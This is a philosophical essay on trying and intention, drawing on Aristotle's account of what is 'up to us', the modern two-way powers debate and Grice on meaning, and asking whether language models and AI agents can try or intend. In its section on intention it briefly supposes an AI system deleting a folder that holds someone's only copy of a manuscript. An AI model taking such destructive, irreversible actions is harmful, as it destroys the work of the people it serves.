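# What can be done by trying, and whether an AI system must be able to try before it can intend

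## The question and its terms

People do some things by setting out to do them, while other things happen in them regardless. One person might ask another to open a jar, recall the name of their first teacher, fall asleep, or digest their lunch. A healthy adult does all four regularly, but the words "try to" fit them differently. That difference bears on the question, in the philosophy of action, of what a person, an animal or a machine must be capable of before it can try or intend to do something.

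Opening a jar is a plain case of doing something by trying. A person grips the lid and twists. She may fail because the lid is stuck, but she can twist harder, and she can stop halfway. Recalling a name is a less plain case. She can try to recall it, perhaps by picturing the classroom, but then the name either comes to her or doesn't. According to the blog post *forms of being active* (2010), the philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy treated remembering as an event that the trying causes. Alfred Mele, another philosopher of action, draws a sharper distinction. According to Goldwasser's *Memory as Skill* (2021), Mele holds that trying to remember is an action, while remembering is something that happens to us, like sneezing or falling asleep. Goldwasser disagrees because people learn to remember better with practice and can intervene in the process, much as they can with a bodily skill.

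A person told to "try to get some sleep" can follow this ordinary advice by lying down, darkening the room and putting away her phone. "Try to digest your lunch" would be stranger advice. *Trying without fail* (Holguín and Lederman, 2022) uses digestion as an example of a process that can be under way in a person who is not trying to digest anything. The meaning of "digest" does not rule out digesting by trying. We can imagine an animal that digests, or delays digesting, at will, but human physiology does not allow it. So what a creature can do by trying depends at least partly on its make-up, and what humans can do by trying may differ from what a machine can.

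### Direct and indirect endeavour

In this report, to endeavour is to set oneself to bring something about. "Endeavour" and "trying" are interchangeable except where an author gives one of them a special sense. Direct endeavour is doing a thing by setting out to do it, as with the jar. Indirect endeavour is arranging conditions under which the thing will happen, as with sleep. Digestion also allows indirect endeavour in a weak sense, since a person can eat something light and let her stomach digest it.

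William Alston drew finer distinctions between kinds of control in 1988, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) explains in discussing whether people can believe things at will. Alston's "basic" control covers what a person can do merely by deciding to, such as calling up an image of a pink elephant. Control over opening a door or turning on a light is also immediate, but it depends on working hinges or wiring. Long-range control covers projects such as lowering one's blood pressure, which take many separate actions over weeks or months. The last category is mere influence, as when someone spends time with relatives who have different politics and her own views shift without her having aimed at it.

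Opening a door is a direct endeavour, because a person who sets out to open it simply opens it, provided the hinges work. Lowering one's blood pressure is an indirect one. Many writers on belief now draw the line elsewhere, reserving the phrase "direct control" for the elephant and counting the door as indirect.

Recalling a name is a borderline case between what people do directly and what they do indirectly. Galen Strawson, whose view Goldwasser also discusses, holds that in thinking people only ever prepare their minds and wait for the content to arrive, which would make all recall indirect. If Goldwasser is right that remembering is a skill, some recall is direct. The dispute also matters for AI systems, because much of what people ask of them, such as answering a question or supplying a fact, is more like recalling a name than opening a jar.

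### Capacity, exercise and trying

A capacity is a power to do or undergo something, and it can exist without being used. A glass is fragile even while it sits unbroken on a shelf. A trained tennis player can, in one sense, serve even when she is miles from a court and has no racquet. Both examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), which uses "ability" more narrowly to mean a power that relates an agent to an action. On that definition, the power to speak French is an ability, but the power to understand it is not, because understanding a sentence is not typically an action.

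Crediting a machine with "abilities" in the narrower sense would already mean calling it an agent, which is part of what is in dispute. "Capacity" leaves that question open. Kasirzadeh and McGeer begin *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems* from a similar contrast between dispositions of objects, such as fragility, and abilities of agents.

To exercise a capacity is to do or undergo what it is a capacity for. This usage follows a thesis, championed by the philosopher Alan Millar and examined by Carter, that nobody exercises an ability without succeeding. Someone who strains at a jar that will not open has tried to open it but has not exercised her capacity to open jars. The thesis is open to argument, but it is useful because it distinguishes an attempt from an exercise. A capacity is exercisable by endeavour when its possessor can exercise it by setting out to do so. Humans can exercise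 their capacity to open jars in this way, but not their capacity to digest.

Holguín and Lederman use "try" in a permissive sense that doesn't require strain. In this sense, a person who effortlessly raises her arm may have tried to raise it, and a person who buys plane tickets to Nepal may already count as having tried to climb Everest. They acknowledge that the word also has a more demanding sense, as in "I can beat him without even trying". The permissive sense suits a question about machines better, because we can ask whether a machine can try without first settling whether it can exert itself.

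In his short essay *Trying*, McGinn argues that people can try to lift a weight, calculate in their heads, remember or imagine, but cannot try to perceive, believe, know, desire or feel an emotion. On his account, a person can try to get a better look at something but cannot try to see it "just like that". McGinn counts remembering as an action and Mele does not, so even the standard human examples are disputed.

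### Intention

An intention is a commitment to doing something, or the aim with which someone does something. The definition has two parts because the word has several uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) begins with three, which the jar can illustrate. On Monday a person may intend to open the jar on Friday. On Friday she opens it intentionally, whereas if she had accidentally knocked it off the shelf and the lid had flown off, she would have opened it unintentionally. She also opens it with the further aim of making a sandwich.

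One of these uses can apply where another does not. Donald Davidson recognised cases of "pure intending", in which a person intends to do something but has taken no step towards it. Someone may intend to review a book, for example, without having opened it yet. Elizabeth Anscombe, in her book on intention, pointed to idle actions, which people perform intentionally but for no particular reason, and so without a further aim. People can also intentionally bring about something they did not intend. In the usual example, a man whose job is to pump water into a house learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. Some philosophers hold that he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although their deaths are not part of his aim.

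An intention is also more than a strong desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates this with a case drawn from Michael Bratman, who made commitment central to the theory of intention. A woman wants clean teeth and believes that only a dentist can clean them. She may want and believe this for years, but she will not take steps to see the dentist until she intends to go.

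Davidson also holds that a single action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Suppose a man flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a burglar. On Davidson's view he has performed one action. He intentionally flipped the switch and turned on the light, but he unintentionally alerted the burglar. Asking whether an AI system acted intentionally when it deleted a folder is therefore incomplete unless we specify a description of the action. The system may have intentionally freed disk space and, in the same operation, unintentionally destroyed somebody's only copy of a manuscript.

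### The endeavour condition

Some writers tie intention closely to what one can set oneself to do. McGinn holds that where there is no action there can be no trying, deciding or intending. Linne, in *Intention and Reasons for Action*, a minor essay on Anscombe, argues that a person who neither makes an effort nor plans to make one has only a wish. Linne therefore denies that a sunflower intends to turn towards the light, since it turns because of what its DNA encodes and makes no effort.

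Remarks like these rest on the general claim that we may attribute trying or intention to something only if it has a relevant capacity that it can exercise by trying. This report calls this the endeavour condition, which is not an established term. The claim has two versions, which differ in strength and in what they apply to.

- The object version concerns a single act. A system can try or intend to do A only if doing A is something it can pursue by endeavour.
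- The agent version concerns the whole system. It can try or intend anything only if at least one of its capacities is exercisable by endeavour.

The object and agent versions give different results for a woman who has just eaten lunch. She cannot try to digest it, because there is nothing left for her to do, so on the object version she cannot intend to digest it either. She still meets the agent version's requirement, because she can do other things by trying, such as opening a jar. Similarly, showing that an AI system cannot acquire a belief by trying would not settle whether it can intend to send an email.

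A sensible defender of the object version will count indirect as well as direct endeavour as pursuit, since otherwise it would rule out everyday intentions such as being asleep by eleven or getting fit. Applied to trying, the object version is close to a truism, because endeavour simply is trying, so it makes a substantial claim only about intention. The agent version is more demanding, because a capacity is exercisable by endeavour only if its possessor can succeed. A being that tried many things and could never succeed at any of them would be a counterexample to the agent version.

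Put to work on AI, the agent version yields a short argument:

1. A system can try or intend only if it has capacities exercisable by endeavour.
2. Present AI systems have no such capacities.
3. So present AI systems neither try nor intend.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. A convincing case of something that intends but can do nothing by trying would refute premise 1. Total paralysis is not obviously such a case, because a paralysed person can still do mental arithmetic or picture something by trying. She would have to lose those abilities too, and it is then unclear whether there would still be anyone who could intend anything.

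A theory of intention that doesn't mention trying would also weaken the case for premise 1. The leading candidate is the causal theory, which Davidson pioneered. In its simplest form, a man goes to the barber intentionally if his desire for a haircut and his belief that he can get one there cause him to go. Davidson himself raised a problem for this theory. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. A defender of premise 1 can reply that this is because he never tried to let go. Causal theorists could repair the theory in other ways, such as by requiring that the desire keep guiding the movement while it happens. If one of these repairs works without relying on trying, premise 1 loses much of its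 appeal.

### Language models and AI agents

Premise 2 is about particular machines, so it depends on how they work. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numerical settings, which engineers train to continue text. The network takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. A program uses those probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, so a reply of two hundred words takes a few hundred repetitions. In the first stage of training, engineers run the network over enormous quantities of text and adjust its settings to raise the probability of the token that came next. A network with only this training may continue a question with an answer, or with five more questions, as on an exam paper. In instruction training,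 engineers train the network further on requests paired with suitable replies, and usually also adjust it towards replies that people or automatic checks have scored highly. After that, the network usually responds to a request with text that carries it out.

A model by itself produces only text. It becomes an AI agent when programmers run it in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a file editor. The program running the loop gives the model a task and a description of the tools. When the model's output has the form of a tool request, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, until the output marks the task as finished or the program reaches a limit. In this way the model's outputs change files, websites and other systems. Engineers call such a system an agent, but it may or may not be one in the sense that matters to philosophers of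 action.

Someone who accepts premise 2 may compare all this to digestion, since text goes in, a computation runs, a token comes out, and the system never sets itself to do anything. The comparison has some force, but a physiologist could describe a hand opening a jar in much the same way, with nerve signals in place of tokens. The defender of premise 2 therefore needs to explain why the low-level description rules out trying in the machine but not in the person.

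Evidence against premise 2 would have to show that a system produced a result because it had set itself to do so. It would be relevant if the system pursued the same end by changing means, or if it could hold back or stop midway. Goldwasser reports the latter capacity as Mele's minimum for action. Neither would be decisive alone, since a thermostat keeps to one temperature and a washing machine stops when someone presses a button.

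How researchers describe model capabilities also bears on premise 2. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability* (2024) proposes, roughly, that a model has a capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The quotation marks are in the original, and the paper then puts the proposal in a form that evaluators can apply to language models. If "tried" has its ordinary meaning, ordinary talk of model capabilities already assumes that models can try. If it is a technical term for some measurable condition, the proposal doesn't affect the premise.

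Premise 2 might also be true of a bare language model and false of an agent that runs on the same model, because the agent's loop lets it try again for the same goal after a step fails. But the two are not clearly different in this respect, since many current models write out their working at length before they answer, and switch from one approach to another within a single reply.

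## Aristotle on which capacities are up to us

The idea that some of a creature's capacities are up to it and others are not goes back at least to Aristotle, in the fourth century BC. He never set out a theory of what people can do by trying, but he touches on the subject in the *Metaphysics* while classifying powers, in *On the Soul* while distinguishing perception from thought and imagination from judgement, and in the *Nicomachean Ethics* while asking what people deserve praise and blame for.

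Most of these passages share the Greek phrase *eph' hēmin*. Translators often render it "in our power", but Campbell (2026), in *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle*, prefers "up to us", because the phrase is unrelated to *dunamis*, Aristotle's word for a power. Aristotle can therefore say that an act is up to someone without implying anything about what kind of power it involves.

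### Heat and medicine

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle divides powers into rational and non-rational ones. A power is, for him, an origin of change in something else, or in the thing itself considered as something else. The second half covers a doctor who treats herself, since she is cured as a patient and not as a doctor. A hot thing's power to heat is non-rational. Rational powers include the arts and productive sciences, such as housebuilding and medicine, his main example.

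In book IX, chapter 2, Aristotle says that a non-rational power has only one result, while a rational power can produce contrary results. A hot thing can only heat, but medicine concerns both health and disease, because medical knowledge is an account (*logos*) of what health is, from which one can also tell what disease is. Suppose, as one ancient commentator did, that health is the right balance of hot and wet elements in a living body. Disease is then the lack of that balance, so anyone who knows what health is also knows what disease is. But health is a single condition, while a body can be out of balance in countless ways, so disease can be defined only as the absence of health. Aristotle says that medicine concerns health in its own right and disease only incidentally.

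This creates a puzzle, which he takes up in chapter 5. A non-rational power has to act whenever the thing that has it meets something it can act on, in the right conditions. If a fire is next to some wax and nothing is in the way, the fire heats the wax. Aristotle shows that medicine cannot work like this by supposing that it does:

1. A doctor is with a patient whose condition she can change, and nothing hinders her.
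2. If medicine were like heat, these circumstances would be enough to make it produce its effect.
3. Medicine is a power for both health and disease, so it would produce both in the same patient at the same time.
4. That is impossible.
5. So something besides the power and the circumstances must decide which of the two results.

Aristotle calls this further thing "desire or choice" ("desire or will" in an older version of the same translation). Choice, *prohairesis* in Greek, is a desire that a person reaches by deliberating.

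Once the doctor decisively desires a result, she necessarily produces it, provided the patient is present and in a suitable state. Aristotle sees no need to add "if nothing external prevents it", because her power is a power to act under certain conditions, which include the absence of hindrances. Someone who wants to do two contrary things at once will not do both, because she has no power to do both at once. The chapter therefore requires only that the outcome depend on what the doctor wants. It does not say that a doctor who decisively wants to heal could still hold back.

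A doctor who wants to heal a patient must still work out what to do, and Aristotle describes her reasoning in book VII, chapter 7. *Aristotle's Rational Powers and the Explanation of Action* (Grgić, 2020) uses this passage to explain how an art produces anything. The doctor thinks that if the patient is to be healthy, his body must be in a uniform state, and that this requires warming him. She can warm him, perhaps by rubbing, and Aristotle says that this step is already up to her. Her reasoning ends there and the treatment begins, following the same steps in reverse. Healing is therefore an indirect endeavour that rests on a direct one, the rubbing.

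However, Aristotle's rational powers differ from the capacities we can exercise by trying. Grgić points out that for Aristotle there is no rational power to raise one's arm, although people raise their arms at will. He argues that rational powers cover only the arts and the teaching of subjects such as geometry. Aristotle also says that only living things have rational powers, which would exclude machines if we accepted it as stated.

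### Thinking, perceiving, imagining and forming opinions

In *On the Soul*, book II, chapter 5, Aristotle compares perceiving with using knowledge one already has, and describes three stages of knowing. A person who has never studied grammar is a knower only in the sense that human beings can learn. Someone who has studied it can use her knowledge at will, if nothing interferes. She is a knower in the fullest sense while she is using it, for example when she recognises a particular letter A.

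An animal is born with the power to perceive, so it starts at the same stage as the trained grammarian. But Aristotle says (at 417b in the standard numbering) that a person can think when he wishes, while perceiving is not up to him, because a perceptible object must be there. This is because perception is of individual things, which are outside us, while knowledge is of universals, which are "in a sense within the soul". The grammarian already has what she needs to think about the letter A, but she needs the page to see this particular A. Aristotle compares the senses to fuel, which needs something already burning to set it alight.

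Aristotle's claim that we can think when we wish applies to people who have already learned something and can call it to mind. It doesn't follow that anyone can think of the answer to a new problem whenever she wishes. His claim that perceiving is not up to us still allows for indirect effort, since a person who wants to see the A can find the book and light a lamp.

In book III, chapter 3 (427b), Aristotle says that imagining is up to us whenever we wish, as when people training their memories call up mental pictures. He says that forming an opinion is not, because an opinion must be either true or false.

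Aristotle gives this reason in a single clause, which needs explaining. If a person's house is not on fire, she makes no mistake by picturing it on fire, but she does if she is of the opinion that it is. Her opinion therefore has to follow how things seem to her to be, not how she would prefer them to be. But the argument cannot rest on truth and falsity alone, since he says later in the same chapter that imaginings are mostly false. He adds there that opinion always involves belief, and belief involves conviction. Presumably a wish cannot supply that conviction, a thought that modern arguments against believing at will have developed. Aristotle also notes that thinking something is frightening makes us afraid at once, while merely imagining it affects us no more than a painting of it would.

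Not all imagining is up to us either. Aristotle counts dreams, which merely happen to us, as imagination. He also says that we imagine the sun as a foot across even when we are convinced it is larger than the inhabited part of the earth, and we can't make it look the right size by wishing. The contrast at 427b is therefore best taken as one between picturing something on purpose and forming an opinion.

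### Wish, choice and deliberation

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes a wish (*boulēsis*), which is a desire for some end, from a choice, which is a desire to take a particular step towards one. People wish to be healthy, for example, and choose the things that will make them healthy. Book III, chapter 2, separates the two partly by what they can be about. A person can wish for the impossible, such as never dying, but anyone who claimed to choose it would seem silly. She can also wish for something possible that her own efforts can't bring about, such as victory for a certain actor or athlete, but nobody chooses such things.

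Deliberation has similar limits. As Campbell reconstructs the argument of chapter 3, Aristotle divides causes into nature, necessity, chance and human beings. Only what human beings cause is up to us, and we deliberate only about that. Nobody deliberates about the solstices or about finding buried treasure by chance.

For Aristotle, deliberation starts from an end the person already has and works back through the means, as a doctor works back from health to rubbing. If people come upon something impossible, such as getting money they need when there is no way to get it, they give up. If the thing appears possible, they set about doing it. W. D. Ross translates this as "we try to do it". The Greek verb is *encheirein*, which contains the word for "hand" and means to put one's hand to something.

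This is about as near as Aristotle comes in these chapters to talking about trying. By "possible" he means possible through our own efforts, and he includes what our friends can do for us because the process still starts with us. The thing only has to appear possible. A person who does not know that a jar's lid is glued on can deliberate about how to open it and then set to work.

In chapter 5 Aristotle appeals to what people urge one another to do. Lawgivers punish some acts to discourage them and honour others to encourage them. But nobody, he says, urges us to do things that are neither up to us nor voluntary. Persuading someone not to be hot, in pain or hungry would be pointless, since she would feel it anyway.

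In the same chapter, Aristotle describes a case of indirect control. An unjust man will not become just merely by wishing to, any more than a sick man will get well that way. But the sick man may have brought on his illness by living without restraint and ignoring his doctors, in which case he could once have avoided it. Aristotle compares him to someone who has thrown a stone and cannot call it back, though it was up to him whether to throw it. Near the end of the chapter, Aristotle concludes more generally that we control our actions from beginning to end, but our states of character only at the beginning, as with illnesses.

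Wishing to recover differs from trying to recover. The sick man might still take his medicine, and the doctor's reasoning shows how a wish for health can lead to an action someone can take. But Aristotle is interested in the man's past, and holds him responsible for the illness because of how he used to live, whether or not any treatment would help him now.

### Cases that Aristotle's criteria sort differently

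Aristotle gives several reasons for saying that something is or is not up to a person. They concern whether she can do either of two contrary things, whether an outside object has to be present, whether the result can be judged true or false, and whether there is any point in urging her to do it. He does not combine these into one test, and they lead to different conclusions in some cases.

Healing extends to contraries, but it also needs an outside object. In the chapter where he presents medicine as a power governed by desire, Aristotle also says that a doctor cannot act without a patient in a suitable state. If needing an object were enough to stop something from being up to us, healing would not be up to us either. The difference seems to be that a doctor who is with her patient may still do nothing, whereas a person who looks at a well-lit page with open eyes cannot help seeing it. For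 sight, the object's presence is more or less sufficient as well as necessary. Aristotle mentions only the necessity when he explains why perceiving is not up to us.

Opinions are a problem for the criterion of exhortation. They are not up to us because they are subject to a standard of truth, yet people often argue each other into opinions, and Aristotle wrote the *Rhetoric* on how to do it. People cannot argue each other into hunger. A defender of Aristotle could reply that argument works by making something seem true. A person cannot believe that it is raining just as a favour to a friend who asks her to. The criterion should then be whether a person can do something because someone has asked her to.

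By the criterion of contraries, justice is unlike medicine. Grgić cites Aristotle's remark in book V of the *Ethics* that one science has opposite activities but a settled disposition does not. Health makes us walk only in a healthy way, and a just person's justice does not equip her to cheat. Yet Aristotle argues that virtuous acts are up to us, and people regularly urge one another to be fair. In Plato's dialogue *Hippias Minor*, treating justice as an art like medicine leads Socrates to conclude that only a just person can do wrong willingly, although he admits that he wavers about it.

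Campbell notes that in the *Physics*, Aristotle says a living thing can cause its own walking and its own not walking, unlike heavy and light elements, whose movement is due to nature and not up to them. So a horse's walking can be up to the horse, even though horses have no arts and, on Aristotle's view, make no choices.

### How close this comes to an endeavour condition

Aristotle comes closest to the endeavour condition in his passages on choice and deliberation. He holds that people reach a choice by deliberating, and that they deliberate only about what seems achievable through their own efforts. So they can choose to do something only if it seems to them that they can bring it about. This resembles the object version of the condition, with "choose" in place of "try or intend". Something like the agent version also follows, because a being to which nothing ever seemed achievable through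 its own efforts would have nothing to deliberate about, and so could not choose anything.

Turning this into a claim about intention requires adding things Aristotle does not say. Intention is broader than choice. In III.2 he says that children and other animals act voluntarily without choosing, as does anyone who acts on the spur of the moment. Yet a small child who grabs a slice of cake surely intends to get it. Moreover, people wish for the aims they act on. The doctor chooses the treatment, but she wishes for the health she is aiming at. Aristotle says people can wish for things they cannot bring about, so he has given no reason why they could not also aim at such things.

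Aristotle's restriction on choice also depends on what seems to the person choosing to be in her power, so someone who is badly mistaken about her own powers can still deliberate and choose. The agent version requires a capacity that the system really has.

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle argues that nobody exercises a rational power without desire or choice. The endeavour condition reverses this dependence by claiming that nobody tries or intends without a capacity of the right kind. Aristotle's claim could be true even if the endeavour condition were false, so it does not support the condition. He also holds that animals have desires but no arts, so on his view having desires cannot depend on having a rational power.

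### The modern debate on two-way powers

Some modern philosophers have found a stronger doctrine in these texts. They hold that only agents have two-way powers, which they can exercise or refrain from exercising in the same circumstances. The *Introduction* (2026) to a special issue of the journal *Philosophy* traces the history of the idea. Plato and Aristotle took crafts as their model. Stoic and Christian writers in late antiquity placed the two-way power in the will instead, and in the Middle Ages John Duns Scotus described the will as able to choose something, choose its opposite or not act at all. Few analytic philosophers paid attention to two-way powers for much of the twentieth century, though Anthony Kenny wrote about them in the 1970s. Since the 2000s several have taken them up again, including Maria Alvarez and Helen Steward.

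Kenny also thought Aristotle was mistaken, and Grgić quotes his objection that rational powers need not be two-way, because someone who hears a language they know can't help understanding it. Grgić replies that understanding a language isn't a rational power in Aristotle's sense, since it is not an origin of change in anything else. Whoever is right about Aristotle, Kenny's example shows that a capacity can take years of study to acquire and still operate without the person setting out to use it.

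Alvarez bases her reading on a sentence in *Ethics* III.5, which says that where acting is up to us, not acting is up to us too. She takes this to describe a single power to act or not to act. Campbell thinks the context rules this out. Aristotle has just argued that virtue is up to us, and he needs the sentence only to show that vice is as well. If it was up to someone to do the right thing, it was also up to her not to do it, and she is the cause of the failure. Campbell compares this to Aristotle's remark elsewhere that a ship's captain can cause a wreck by being absent. None of this implies that acting and failing to act are exercises of the same power.

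Steward (2020), in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, starts from the idea that agents settle things that nothing earlier has settled. Water has to dissolve copper sulphate when the two meet in the right conditions, but a person in a chair can, at a given moment, either stand up or stay seated, even if we hold fixed everything that has happened up to then. Steward's argument is close to Aristotle's argument about the doctor. If the powers to stand and to sit at that moment both had to operate once their conditions were met, the person would stand and sit at the same time.

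Steward thinks many animals have two-way powers, and she finds support in the *Metaphysics*, where, in Ross's translation, "the animal" will do whatever it decisively desires. Campbell answers that the Greek verb has no expressed subject and that the surrounding lines are about possessors of rational powers.

She used to allow that radium might also have two-way powers, because perhaps nothing determines when it emits a particle. She has since withdrawn this. Radium has a general power to emit particles, but if the timing is purely random, it does not depend on anything about the radium at that moment, so it would be odd to say that the radium exercised a power to emit a particle just then. On her revised view, a system does not have a two-way power merely because what it does next is undetermined.

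Kim Frost has objected that the idea of a two-way power is unstable, and Steward sets out his argument before replying to it. Suppose we tell powers apart by what they are powers to do. A person who can cry on any day of the week does not have a seven-way power, because "crying" covers every case. If a single description likewise covers both standing up and refraining from standing up, then the power to do either is a one-way power to do whatever fits that description. If no single description covers both, she has two ordinary powers, one to stand up and one to refrain, and there is no third kind of power.

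In reply, Steward gives up the idea that a two-way power has two kinds of exercise. She holds that agency is the power to act, and that people exercise it only in acting. The "two ways" are ways things may go. A person who can sing and has the opportunity may or may not sing, and if she doesn't, she usually exercises no power. Some refrainings are actions, as when someone snubs an acquaintance by not greeting him in the street, and these do count as exercises.

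This answers the objection as Frost states it, but the case for treating Steward's powers as special now depends mostly on a different claim. Almost any power can go unexercised in some circumstances, but Steward's can go unexercised in exactly the circumstances in which they are exercised, including everything that came before. That is incompatible with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. According to the special issue's *Introduction*, Alvarez and Frost have both explored versions of two-way powers that would be compatible with determinism. Aristotle's argument about the doctor doesn't need Steward's stronger claim, since on his account a doctor who decisively desires to heal must do so. Opening a jar by trying doesn't seem to need it either, because people still open jars because they set out to, even if determinism is true.

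Frost thinks that Aristotle's rational powers escape the dilemma. According to Steward, he rejects the assumption that exercising a power always means doing what it is properly a power to do. A doctor who poisons a patient would then still be exercising her medical knowledge, even though medicine is properly a power to heal. In a 2026 paper, Frost argues that two-way powers of this kind consist in systematic knowledge, which explains why neither of the contrary results is an accident. He adds that these powers have little to do with freedom.

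Others doubt that Aristotle's rational powers are two-way in any strict sense. Grgić observes that a doctor can produce disease only because she knows how to produce health. He also relies on Aristotle's remark that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. If she decides to harm a patient, she uses her medical knowledge to do it, but she does not make the decision as a doctor.

Campbell goes further and argues that exercising medical knowledge is simply contemplating what health or disease is. Healing and harming are later results that also require desire. He cites a passage of *On the Soul* where Aristotle says that people with medical knowledge often do not heal, because something other than knowledge controls whether they act on it. If Campbell is right, the ability to heal at will belongs to a person who has medical knowledge, wants the patient to recover and can work out a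 first step, rather than to the knowledge by itself.

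## Grice on control, voluntary expression and reasoning

Aristotle's doctor can treat a patient who is asleep, but to tell him to stay in bed, she needs him to hear her, understand what she means and accept it. The philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988), who taught at Oxford and later at Berkeley, spent much of his career studying what has to happen between two people for one to tell the other something. His account depends partly on what each of them can control.

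### What the speaker intends

*Meaning* (Grice, 1957) starts with two uses of the verb "mean". If a child's spots mean measles, she has measles. But three rings on a bus's bell can mean that the bus is full even when there are empty seats, because the conductor may have made a mistake. Grice calls the spots' meaning natural and the bell's meaning non-natural. He explains non-natural meaning in terms of what someone intends an audience to think or do.

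The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* sets out his analysis clause by clause. A speaker means that something is so if she produces an utterance with these intentions:

1. The audience should come to believe it.
2. The audience should recognise that she intends them to believe it.
3. Their recognising this should be a reason for them to believe it.

"Utterance" covers gestures and drawings as well as words. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), a driver flashes her headlights at an oncoming driver whose lights are off. She wants him to believe that his lights are off, and to believe it partly because he sees that she is trying to tell him so.

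Clause 2 rules out a man who leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that a detective will suspect its owner. He intends to produce a belief, but his plan would fail if the detective realized what he was doing, and he doesn't mean anything by leaving the handkerchief. For clause 3, Grice compares showing Mr X a photograph of his wife with another man and drawing him a picture of the same scene. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he found it by accident, but the drawing would do so only if he took it as an attempt to inform him rather than a doodle. Grice concludes that only the person who draws the picture means something by what he does.

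Clause 3 is the most disputed. Suppose someone says "Rose" to a friend who has forgotten an acquaintance's name. The word reminds the friend of the name whether or not she thinks about the speaker's intentions, but the speaker surely meant that the name was Rose. Stephen Schiffer and others otherwise sympathetic to Grice would drop or weaken the clause. Grice kept it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that one motive was his view of conversation as an example of free activity guided by reasons, which people value.

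The speaker therefore needs an intention about what another person will think, including what he will think about that intention. Grice adds that she must assume some chance that his recognising the intention will help to produce the belief. This is a little like Aristotle's view that people choose only what seems achievable through their own efforts, although "some chance" is a weaker requirement. Telling is also indirect, because the speaker directly makes a noise or flashes a light, and the other person then has to recognise her intention and form the belief.

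### What the audience must be able to do

Grice then asks whether any effect on an audience will do. He imagines a man with an odd constitution. Grice tells the man that he wants him to blush whenever Grice grunts in a special way. From then on, the man blushes whenever he recognises the grunt and, with it, the intention. All three clauses seem to hold, with blushing in place of believing, but recognising the intention causes the man to blush without giving him a reason to.

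Grice does not think the grunt means anything. He concludes that the intended effect must in some sense be within the audience's control, or that recognition of the intention must in some sense be a reason for the audience and "not merely a cause".

He treats these as two ways of putting the same requirement, but they differ. Suppose a woman sees water running down her window and believes that it is raining. She cannot make herself believe that it is dry just by trying, but if a neighbour tells her that a film crew is spraying the street, she will probably change her mind. Her belief responds to reasons, although she can't adopt or drop it at will. A blush is neither voluntary nor responsive to reasons. She may go on blushing even when she is convinced that she has nothing to be embarrassed about.

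Grice tries to liken belief to action. He says that recognising someone's intention to inform us is at least quite like having a motive for accepting what they say, and that we talk of refusing to believe things and of being compelled to believe them. These idioms suggest that people can resist a claim or hold out for better evidence, but they don't show that anyone can come to believe something by trying. The same limit appears in his example of taking offence, where a person snubs an acquaintance in the street, intending to offend him. Grice admits that nobody can straightforwardly decide to be offended but thinks one can refuse to be, so "control" in this example means the power to withhold a response.

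If Grice had required that the audience be able to produce the intended effect by trying, telling people things might not have met the requirement, since it usually aims at belief. In a 1968 paper he revised the intended effects, so that a speaker who gives an order intends the hearer to form an intention, and one who makes a statement intends the hearer to think that the speaker believes it. But the hearer of a statement still has to form a belief, this time about the speaker, so the problem remains.

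The requirement also limits what the grunter can mean, but not what he can intend. He intends to make the man blush, and he succeeds. The object version of the endeavour condition allows this because the grunter can try, by grunting, to make the man blush, even though the man cannot blush by trying.

### From a groan to a message

In *Meaning*, Grice also compares a spontaneous frown with one that a person puts on to convey displeasure. His 1982 paper "Meaning Revisited" develops a similar contrast into a story about two creatures, X and Y. In what Grice calls the initial natural case, X is in pain and nonvoluntarily does something that is evidence of pain (the passage is quoted at the start of the dissertation *Meaning and Emotion*). If X groans, the groan means pain in the way that spots mean measles.

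At the next stage, X makes the same groan voluntarily, to get Y to think that X is in pain. Y may be deceived. Grice then supposes that Y recognises the groan as voluntary. He says this undermines the evidence, because Y no longer has the reason that an involuntary groan would give for concluding that X is in pain.

The following stages supply a different reason. Y also recognises that X wants Y to see that the groan is voluntary. An ordinary deceiver would hide this, so Y is puzzled and may wonder whether X is playing a game. If that explanation doesn't fit, Y can conclude that X is openly trying to get Y to believe that X is in pain. Whether Y believes it depends on whether Y trusts X. *Crude Meaning, Brute Thought* (Bar-On, 2019) describes a last stage in which X no longer needs a groan and can use some other behaviour or device that isn't a natural sign of pain, provided Y can work out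 the intention behind it.

An involuntary groan is a symptom, something that happens in X as digestion does. The first step, to the voluntary groan, makes groaning something X can do by trying, even if Y notices nothing unusual. The later steps add to what X can achieve by groaning and to what Y has to understand, but the pain itself remains something X undergoes.

A creature can do something by trying well before it can mean anything in Grice's sense. A dog might whimper on purpose to get a door opened without wanting anyone to recognise its intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Communication* likewise distinguishes two requirements in Gricean accounts, that the creature produce the signal voluntarily and that it do so with a distinctive set of intentions.

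Mitchell Green has questioned the step at which Y stops believing in the pain. In his commentary *Intention and authenticity in the facial expression of pain*, Green (2003) argues that a person in real pain may voluntarily exaggerate her expression when people who might help are nearby. In a blog post, Speranza (2010) reports another of Green's examples. Someone is annoyed and could keep a straight face, but he lets himself scowl so that the person annoying him will stop. That person can see that the scowl is voluntary and still take it as a sign of genuine anger.

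Green's example also complicates the first step, because the annoyed man already has a tendency to scowl and chooses not to suppress it, rather than producing a scowl without that tendency. Similarly, a groan that a creature could have held in falls between one that escapes and one produced on purpose. A creature might learn to hold in a groan before it learned to produce one without already being inclined to groan.

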